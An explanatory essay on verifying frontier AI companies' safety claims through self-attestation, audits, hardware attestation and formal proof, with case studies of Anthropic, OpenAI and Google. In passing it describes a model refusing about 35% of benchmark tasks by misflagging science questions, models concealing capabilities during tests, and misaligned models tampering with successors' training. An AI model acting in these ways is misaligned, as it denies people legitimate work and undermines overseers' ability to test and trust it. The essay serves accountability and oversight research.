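# Attested, audited and proven: how the safety claims of frontier AI companies can be checked

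## What do AI companies promise, and what are the four ways to check it?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Frontier developers publish promises about how they will test their models, protect them from theft and misuse, and hold them back if they prove too dangerous. Customers, insurers, regulators and rival firms have to decide how far to believe these promises, mostly without seeing inside the companies.

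For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses how dangerous Anthropic's models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic may cut material from the public version for legal, commercial, security or privacy reasons, so it also promises to give the full text to at least 200 employees. It reasons that these employees "will be in a position to raise concerns" if the public version leaves out too much.

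Someone outside Anthropic cannot easily confirm that the 200 employees got the report. Anthropic does not promise to publish a list of recipients, and readers who have only the public version cannot compare it with the full one. An employee might speak up, and Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. But if no employee speaks up, that could mean either that all is well or that nobody wants to make trouble. The best available check is a third-party review that Anthropic will commission about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's "main procedural commitments". Anthropic does not specify whether the 200-employee rule is one of these, and it does not promise to publish the result.

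The promise has also changed. Before July 8, 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted report with all staff who held regular clearance. It narrowed that group in version 3.4 of the policy, citing the sensitivity of some of the material and the company's growth. That was the ninth version since September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Checking whether Anthropic kept its promise therefore requires knowing which version was in force at the time.

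### Safety frameworks, system cards and internal deployment

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are examples. A framework usually has four parts: a capability threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, a safeguard that the developer must then have in place, and a decision about whether to go ahead. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy, for example, allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and Anthropic had put the stricter safeguards in place.

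OpenAI went through all four steps in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. The threshold was the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, describes a model at that level as one that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a Critical rating calls for safeguards during development, while the lower rating, High, calls for them only before release. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's management decides.

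Some of the safeguards came before the final verdict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company isolated its research systems more strictly, extended its monitoring, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. These steps take time and computing power, and OpenAI estimated that the monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. But OpenAI provided no logs or outside confirmation with the announcement, so readers have to rely on its own statement that the two-week pause happened.

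Developers also publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A system card covers a single model, while a framework covers the company's conduct, and the difference can matter. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In the November 9 system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, since the filing rested on what Anthropic expects from future models.

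Anthropic must submit a Risk Report to outside review if it concludes that a model in the report has crossed this threshold and also considers the public version heavily redacted. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can ask for a review in other cases. Otherwise, whether outside review is required depends on Anthropic's own reading of the threshold, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

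Much of what the frameworks now try to govern happens before any release. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for instance to write code or run experiments. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this worries safety researchers. A misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, might tamper with the training of its successor months before the public sees either model. Outside testers, however, have mostly received the finished model shortly before launch. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Developers have begun to write rules for this stage, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the review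 a model goes through before internal deployment. Outsiders can't check promises about internal use by testing the model themselves, as they can with a public product.

### Claims, evidence and the four tiers

A safety commitment is a promise about conduct. The promise itself can't be true or false, but a statement that the company has kept it can, and that statement is a claim. For example, "We will share the report with 200 employees" is a commitment, and "we shared the August report with 200 employees" would be a claim. A claim can also be unfavorable to the company. In October 2024, looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late.

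The verifier is anyone who wants to know whether the claim is true, such as a regulator, a customer, a competitor or a newspaper reader. Evidence is anything the verifier can examine that makes the claim more or less likely to be true, such as a log, a test result or a digital signature. Evidence always depends on a trust assumption, which is a condition the verifier has to take as given for the evidence to count. For example, a log of who opened the August report supports the claim only if nobody altered the log.

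Claims about AI safety fall into four tiers, according to what backs them.

A claim is *self-attested* when its only support is the statement of the company making it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its public bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, after a comparison the company ran itself. The verifier has to assume that Anthropic ran the comparison fairly and reported it fully.

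A claim is *audited* when an independent party with access to non-public evidence has checked it against stated criteria. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a step toward such an audit. Staff of the AI evaluation organization are to spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. Anyone relying on the assessment has to trust that the assessors are competent and independent, and that OpenAI has shown them the relevant evidence.

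A claim is *cryptographically attested* when it is backed by a signature from trusted hardware or by a cryptographic proof that others can check. For example, a processor might sign a statement that a server is running a particular version of a safety filter, and a customer could verify the signature remotely. The customer then no longer needs to trust the company on that point, but does need to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

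A claim is *formally proven* when a machine-checked proof shows that it follows from a precise specification and stated assumptions. For example, an engineer might prove that the program guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot release them without two approvals. The verifier must still assume that the specification captures what people care about and that the real machine behaves like the one in the proof.

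Stronger backing tends to attach to narrower claims, so a higher tier isn't better for every claim. A proof can show what a piece of code does without showing that the company ever ran it. An auditor can investigate whether managers overrode their own safety staff, which no chip can measure. The tier a claim can reach depends on the kind of claim, and a single commitment often contains several claims that belong in different tiers.

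### Three meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" can confuse readers because law, accounting and computing use it differently. In law, to attest is to declare formally, usually with a signature, that something is true or that one has witnessed it, as the witnesses to a will do. In an accounting attestation engagement, an independent practitioner examines a matter that someone else is responsible for and reports on it. In computing, attestation is a hardware function. The chip computes a short fingerprint, called a measurement, of the code it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. A remote party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected.

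A company that advertises "attested" safeguards could mean that a manager signed a form, that an outside examiner reviewed the evidence, or that a processor produced a signature. A verifier has to take very different things on trust in each case. This ambiguity already appears in the industry's documents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a page on arrangements for outside assessors, has a heading "Employee discussions and attestation", which refers to something very different from signed hardware measurements.

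From here on, "self-attested" has its legal meaning, that the company vouches for itself. "Audited" includes the accountants' examination. "Attestation" on its own means the signed hardware measurement, and "cryptographically attested" covers both that measurement and the cryptographic proofs.

### From principles to verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020) gave the fullest early account of how outsiders could check such statements, before any of the current frameworks existed. The report had 59 authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, and it grew out of a 2019 workshop. At that time, companies usually showed good intentions by publishing ethical principles, and more than 80 AI organizations had done so.

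Brundage and colleagues saw value in published principles because they give outsiders a standard for judging a company. But they complained that principles are not binding and often do not lead to any particular action, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company is living up to them and naturally suspect "ethics washing". They compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions, norms and technology that surround it rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

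They proposed verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. A statement that a named system went through a named test qualifies, unlike "We develop AI responsibly." Several groups have reason to want such claims. A user may want to know whether a translation service really protects confidential documents, and a regulator may need to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. A developer may want to know whether its competitors are cutting corners, since a firm that cannot check this has a reason to cut corners too.

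Brundage and colleagues sorted the means of checking into three groups:

- Institutional mechanisms act on people and their incentives. The report concentrates on third-party auditing, red teaming (organized attempts to find flaws by thinking like an attacker), bounties for people who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of information about incidents.
- Software mechanisms concern particular AI systems. They comprise audit trails, interpretability research (the study of how a system arrives at its outputs) and machine learning methods that protect privacy.
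- Hardware mechanisms concern the computers. The authors wanted secure hardware for machine learning, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing power for academics, who could then test companies' claims themselves.

This grouping sorts mechanisms by where they sit, while the four tiers sort claims by what supports them. Interpretability, for instance, is a software mechanism, but its results could appear in a company's own system card or in an auditor's findings. The 2020 report left formal proof mostly to an appendix because it was chiefly concerned with claims that evidence can make likely or unlikely but that nobody can establish with certainty. It also warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that checking claims would not by itself make developers behave responsibly.

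Since then, the companies have adopted the vocabulary of claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as ones that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report presents its argument about misalignment as a series of numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely" in Anthropic's models. Critics can challenge that specific claim, but a statement of probability about something unknown is far harder to refute than a statement about who received a report.

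Law has also begun to influence what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Auditing has developed since 2020, when Brundage and colleagues could recommend only a task force to study how to conduct and fund it. In January 2026, Brundage and a largely different group of coauthors proposed four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels range from AAL-1, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, to AAL-4, where they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and his coauthors place the best current practice at AAL-1 and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and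 organizational reasons.

In the autumn of 2026 the leading companies agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access resembling an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes that the company has begun working with such evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they organize their work around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims, in keeping with the 2020 report. On November 16 OpenAI announced a first round with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

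Within two weeks, there was disagreement over whether the pilot kept a pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made on September 12 to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot and the choice of partners but argued that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz granted that it plausibly satisfied a weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the one OpenAI cited.

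## How is a safety claim sorted by the check it allows?

A developer might write in a system card, "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release and it was below our threshold." A log could show that the developer ran a test, but not that it set the threshold at the right level. A reader therefore has to split the statement into separate claims before assigning each one to one of the four tiers.

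### The sorting procedure

The verifier begins by splitting the statement into parts that can each be true or false. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026), a proposal for auditing what language models write, recommends recording which parts depend on which others. It also recommends that auditors decide what evidence they will accept before they see any results. This is good advice for safety claims too, because a verifier who starts from the company's evidence may ask only the questions that can be answered with it.

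The verifier then asks four questions about each part:

1. Who produces the evidence?
2. What must the verifier take on trust?
3. Does the evidence cover the system in use?
4. How soon does the evidence go stale?

An outside evaluator's report can still rest on evidence the company produced, such as a spreadsheet of scores. The evaluator produces its own evidence if it runs the test again, but the verifier must then trust different things, such as the evaluator's competence, its independence from the company that pays it, and the software that scores the answers.

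Sound evidence can also be about the wrong system. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, suggests asking what the company claims, what it actually tested, and whether the test supports the claim. A model's name doesn't always identify what was tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is provided without the relevant safeguards to a small number of trusted partners. A test of Fable 5 could therefore make the underlying model look less dangerous than it is.

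According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators running the Agents' Last Exam test reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and switched to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so a tester who read just the responses could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

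Brundage and colleagues warned in January 2026 that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when a key condition fails. A claim about a past event, such as that a company ran a test in May, stays true, but by August the test may provide little evidence about the model that customers are using.

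The verifier uses these answers to assign the claim a tier, which depends on the evidence that verifier has. The same claim can be audited for a regulator who holds the auditor's signed findings and self-attested for a newspaper reader who knows only that the company says it passed an audit.

It helps to record both the tier each part has now and the highest tier it could reach. A claim that nobody has audited is self-attested today, even if an auditor could check it in an afternoon. A gap between the two tiers means that better evidence is possible but the company has not supplied it. If a claim is already at its highest tier, asking for stronger evidence is pointless unless the company makes a different claim.

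Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a similar comparison for laws and guidelines. They estimate how much access to a model an outsider would need to check what companies are supposed to show under each one, and compare this with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. For all seven instruments they examined most closely, evaluators had too little access to check at least some of the claims. Their estimates of evaluators' access come from voluntary agreements made in 2024 and 2025, before the leading companies agreed to host embedded evaluators. They also point out that a company can satisfy a statute with its own paperwork even when the underlying claim is hard for anyone else to check.

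### A capability test, part by part

Statements about testing a model before release are common. The AI Agent Index, a database at MIT, records a 2025 example in which Google DeepMind concluded that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had not crossed the company's threshold for model autonomy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument, because it treats a system as safe on the basis of what the system cannot do.

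The statement has five parts, and they can reach different tiers.

| Part of the claim | Highest tier it could reach | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran a test before release | Cryptographically attested | The chip and its manufacturer, and that the program was a meaningful test |
| It tested the weights that it later released | Cryptographically attested | The chip and its manufacturer, and that any change in safeguards does not matter |
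| It tried hard enough to draw out the capability | Audited | The auditor's skill, and that attackers have no better methods |
| The result was as reported | Cryptographically attested, with a formal proof possible for the scoring program | That the scoring program measures the right thing |
| The threshold is in the right place | Audited | The auditor's judgement about how much capability is dangerous |

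A developer's logs can support its claim that it ran a test, and an outside evaluator can confirm the claim by watching the test or running it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can attest to the code it runs. Outsiders could then verify the run without seeing the model's weights, although they would have to trust the hardware's supplier. To show that the test came before release, the developer would also need a dated record that it could not alter later.

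A developer may claim that it tested the weights it later released. Developers often keep training a model after early tests, so the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, notes whether a developer ran its final safety tests on the version it released. A hash commitment could support this claim. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of the weights file when it runs the test, and trusted hardware later checks that the model serving customers has the same fingerprint. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though, could have matching fingerprints but different safeguards.

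Engineers in other fields have long checked this separately. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a framework for arguing that an engineered system is trustworthy, includes a subclaim that the software under test is the actual software. In one example, engineers have checked their method of judging test results, but only on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without further information, the earlier check provides no evidence about the new version.

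A company may claim that it tried hard enough to bring out a model's capabilities in testing. This matters because a model may fail a test either because it lacks the capability or because the testers did not know how to bring it out. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what an inability argument needs to address the second possibility. A red team first works out how someone could use the model to cause serious harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are simpler tasks the model would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer has trained it specifically to pass them, and the developer must have reason to think that such training reliably brings out what the model can do. The red team must also be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people who will use the model.

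Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a formula that shows why effort matters so much. Let *c* be the claim that the model lacks the capability, and let *e* be the evidence that it scored below the threshold. The weight of the evidence is then

(P(e given c) − P(e given not c)) / (P(e given c) + P(e given not c)).

Suppose a harmless model would score below the threshold 95% of the time. If the test is thorough, a dangerous model might score below it only 5% of the time, and the weight is 0.9. If the test is weak, a dangerous model might do so 65% of the time, and the weight falls to about 0.19. The company could report the same score in both cases. Real figures are hard to obtain, so Bloomfield and Rushby generally recommend rough estimates such as "low" and "high".

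Seth and Sankarapu also point out that a model that hides something during a test leaves the same record as a model with nothing to hide. If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, the testers know that it can, but they learn much less if it fails. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral tests as evidence for narrow limits on capability where the stakes are moderate, but not for ruling out catastrophic capabilities. They want evaluators to examine the model's internal computations as well, though they concede that the methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter. Such evidence would improve the audit but would not move the claim to a higher tier, because someone would still have to judge whether the effort was enough.

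To support the claim that a test result was as reported, trusted hardware could sign the score, and a formal proof could show that the scoring program calculates it correctly from the recorded answers. Neither would catch a mistake in how the developer set up the test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software written by other AI systems, describes such a mistake. The researchers' testing software silently failed every test that ran the same check on several inputs. They found out only when the system that had written the software under test rejected the supposed failures. The same fault would be more dangerous in a capability test, because a model that seems to fail every task looks safe.

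An auditor can check whether a company's threshold follows from its account of the danger, but competent auditors could still disagree about whether the threshold is in the right place. Companies set their own thresholds and revise them. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post on its safety framework that it later updated, announced a new set of Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains from April 17, 2026. Such a change may well be an improvement, but it can alter what "below our threshold" means for a model that has stayed the same.

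When a system card is the only evidence, all five parts are self-attested. If an outside evaluator then runs the tests, both the running of the tests and the result are audited. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights and its serving hardware later confirms it, the identity of the weights is cryptographically attested. The placement of the threshold is still self-attested, and so is the claim about effort if the evaluator had only three days and no permission to train the model on the tasks.

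### The weakest part

The whole statement supports a conclusion about safety only if all five parts are true, so a verifier cannot be more confident in the whole than in its most doubtful part. Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each part. For example, if a verifier is 99% sure of each of four parts but only 60% sure that the developer tried hard enough, confidence in the whole is 0.99⁴ × 0.6, or about 58%. Perfect evidence for the four strong parts would raise this only to 60%, while raising confidence in the weak part to 80% would raise it to 77%.

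Small doubts also add up when no part of an argument is especially weak. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument came from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which breaks such a claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The part they studied had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component. They expect that to be very hard to achieve, especially for components that involve predictions.

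This arithmetic applies only when the claim depends on every part. If a developer has two different tests and either would be enough to support the claim, a flaw in one does less damage. Barrett and colleagues suggest that arguments with several independent lines of support might do better than the one they studied.

A claim's tier records what kind of backing it has, not how likely it is to be true. A verifier may have good reason to believe a self-attested claim, for instance if a lie would be easy to expose. If any necessary part of a statement is self-attested, a sensible rule is to call the whole statement self-attested and list the tiers of the other parts beside it. Otherwise a company could point to a cryptographic signature on the weights and give readers the impression that the signature also covers the judgement about safety.

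### Are the tiers a ladder?

If the claim stays the same, the tiers can to some extent be ranked, with the company's word at the bottom and formal proof at the top. For the earlier claim that a program cannot release a model's weights without two approvals, the company can give its word. An auditor can read the program and try to break it, but might miss a rare combination of inputs. A formal proof is stronger than the audit because it can cover every input that the specification allows.

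Cryptographic attestation checks something different from a proof or an audit. A proof covers what a program does, and attestation uses a chip's signature to show whether a server has loaded that program. A verifier who wants to know that the weights are safe needs both, plus an auditor to check that nobody can copy the weights another way, such as from a backup drive.

Formal proof is the strongest check where it applies, but some claims cannot currently be proven. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that today's models are so opaque that developers have to find out how they behave by experiment and cannot prove it by analysis. For example, nobody can currently prove that a large language model is unable to help with a cyberattack, so an audit of careful tests is the best available evidence for that claim.

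Even where a proof is possible, its specification may not match the intended claim. According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), this can happen when an AI system translates an author's claim into formal language and keeps revising the translation until a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts it. The proof is then valid, but it may prove a different claim from the author's.

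*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying AI depend on unexamined assumptions, made to turn a messy governance problem into one a computer can handle. A dishonest developer could exploit these assumptions to win undeserved trust. Audits have a similar weakness, since an auditor may also use the wrong criteria. But a good auditor can notice this and report it, whereas a chip will sign a measurement of whatever code it has loaded.

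The order of the tiers therefore helps compare two pieces of evidence for the same claim, as long as the trust assumptions hold. If someone has stolen the chip's signing key, an honest auditor's visit is better evidence than the signature.

### Past facts, present properties, judgements and future conduct

The highest tier that a claim can reach depends largely on what kind of claim it is.

Claims about past facts, such as "we ran this test in May", can be self-attested, audited or cryptographically attested. Cryptographic attestation is possible only if the company had its hardware sign the record, or published a fingerprint of it, at the time. If it did neither, an auditor can still interview staff and compare logs. Claims about the past cannot be formally proven, because logic alone cannot establish that something happened.

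Claims about present properties can reach any of the four tiers, depending on the property. Engineers can prove what a small program does, hardware can attest that a server has loaded it, and auditors can inspect how staff use it. These claims also become outdated fastest, because an update can make them false.

Judgements can be self-attested or audited, but no stronger check is possible. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. No signature or proof could have shown in advance that "very low" was too optimistic. An auditor could have asked what evidence Anthropic had considered and what would have changed its assessment.

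When a company makes a promise about future conduct, such as "we will pause training if the model reaches this level", others can check today only whether it is in a position to keep that promise. An auditor can look at the company's procedures and its record on earlier promises. Sometimes a company can also replace part of a promise with a property that can be checked now. Instead of promising that two managers will approve every transfer of the weights, it can install a program that blocks any transfer without two approvals. Proof and attestation can then support the claim about the program, but others must still trust the company's promise not to remove it.

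A promise can also be precise but have little evidence to support it. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) therefore rates a document's quality separately from the confidence its evidence deserves. Samadi applied this to OpenAI's promise to publish information about its test results for major deployments. The promise scored three out of four for stating what it covers, but two out of four for capability evidence, because the passage doesn't describe the tests. Under Samadi's rules, a claim that depends mainly on redacted, unspecified or future evidence gets a "low" confidence label, however well the company has written it.

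### How many public claims can an outsider check?

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines 61 claims from 16 public documents and other artifacts by 12 model creators. It scores each claim on a six-field rubric designed to show whether an outsider could reproduce the claim using only the information released with it. Just 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

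The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders had no access to the setting in which the company ran it. Companies could fix the first two problems by writing more carefully, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to help them. Lack of access is harder to fix, since companies have good reasons to keep some tests and models private. An auditor or trusted hardware could help.

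The sample is small, and Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a true share of about 13% to 33%. The real uncertainty is greater, because claims from the same document are likely to share the same faults. The sample also includes claims about performance and reliability, so the 21% does not describe safety claims alone.

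The choice of rubric also matters. Chaudhury designed this one for the study, and another researcher might draw the line elsewhere. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which scores what developers reveal about how well they can monitor their models' written reasoning, acknowledges this problem. Its 1-to-5 scale defines only the two ends, and two of its authors assigned the scores without testing whether independent raters would agree.

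Chaudhury's measure also differs from the four tiers. A claim can count as directly verifiable before anyone has checked it, and may turn out to be false. A claim that an auditor has confirmed from confidential records could fail the rubric, because the public can't repeat the check. The 21% is best read as a rough estimate of how often a reader could do without an auditor.

*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study by Mahule, had a similar result. It examined 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that tests language models. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported. This isn't directly comparable with Chaudhury's figure, since a claim can have good support without being reproducible. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% not substantiated at all.

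## What does a company's own statement establish?

A frontier developer's system card establishes what the company said and when, but not whether it is true. Most public information about frontier safety is likewise backed only by the company's word, including risk reports and statements that a company has followed its framework or the law. Some statements go only to officials. In California, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and these summaries are confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

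In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined system cards and similar documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He argues that a serious system card lets a reader follow the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the card may still be candid and detailed, but the reader has to accept the company's judgement without seeing the reasoning behind it.

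A company's unsupported statement can still be evidence, but its value depends on what the company stands to lose by lying. Suppose a company that ran its promised tests would always say so, and one that skipped them would say the same 80% of the time. On the formula that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, the statement would have a weight of only 0.11. If fear of exposure cut the 80% to 10%, the weight would rise to 0.82.

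### The incentive condition

A company that makes a false safety claim can lose customers and staff, and it can be sued. State officials can sue it for deceiving consumers. The Florida Attorney General, for example, is suing OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Investors can sue over material false statements, which gives a company reason to be careful in a securities filing.

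Some laws also punish false safety statements directly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, prohibits them, but legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. They also exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

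A company that weighs only costs and benefits will avoid a false claim when

p × L > G.

Here G is what the company gains from the claim, p is the chance that someone exposes it and a penalty follows, and L is the total loss if that happens.

Statutory fines of $1 million to $3 million are small compared with a large developer's revenue. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day.

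Suppose a developer of that size has promised a round of tests that takes two weeks. It skips the tests, claims to have run them, and releases its model two weeks early. If the model adds 1% to revenue, the company gains about $26 million. A fine of $3 million would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the fine would have to be about $260 million to offset that gain.

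Now suppose that exposure would also drive away customers worth 2% of one quarter's revenue, or $340 million.

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of a $3 million fine alone | Expected cost of the fine and lost customers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.15 million | $17 million |
| 20% | $0.6 million | $69 million |
| 100% | $3 million | $343 million |

When lost customers are included, lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of exposure passes about 7.6%. Abolishing the fine would change that threshold by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas raising the chance of exposure from 5% to 20% quadruples the expected cost of lying. The 1% and 2% are invented, but the fine would have little direct effect under most plausible figures. It can matter indirectly, since an official finding that a company lied may convince its customers to leave.

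The condition applies to deliberate lies. It does much less to restrain a company that believes an optimistic report, or one that words a claim so loosely that nobody can prove it false. And a company that finds a promise too burdensome can rewrite it instead of lying.

### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

Anyone can check whether a company has published a system card, so a failure to publish one will almost certainly be noticed. Several companies still failed to publish one in 2025, which suggests they expected the penalty to be small.

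Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card (also called a system card). Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Some weeks later, Google published a technical report, which critics said was short on detail. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson explained the omission by saying that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (reprinted in *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*). Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and did not respond to Nolan's questions (2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

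OpenAI's answer about GPT-4.1 may well have been fair, but it also shows how much a promise depends on who decides which models it covers.

A dispute over what OpenAI had promised began in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and Midas found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

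*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode responded that the text did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

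OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it, and judged the fact on which that interpretation depended. Midas could challenge the interpretation because the framework was public. It had much less basis for challenging OpenAI's judgment of the model's autonomy, and could only point out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

The most important rewriting concerned promises to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments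 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some cited what competitors might do. A company that openly withdraws a promise has not lied, so the incentive condition doesn't apply, but anyone who relied on the promise has still lost its protection.

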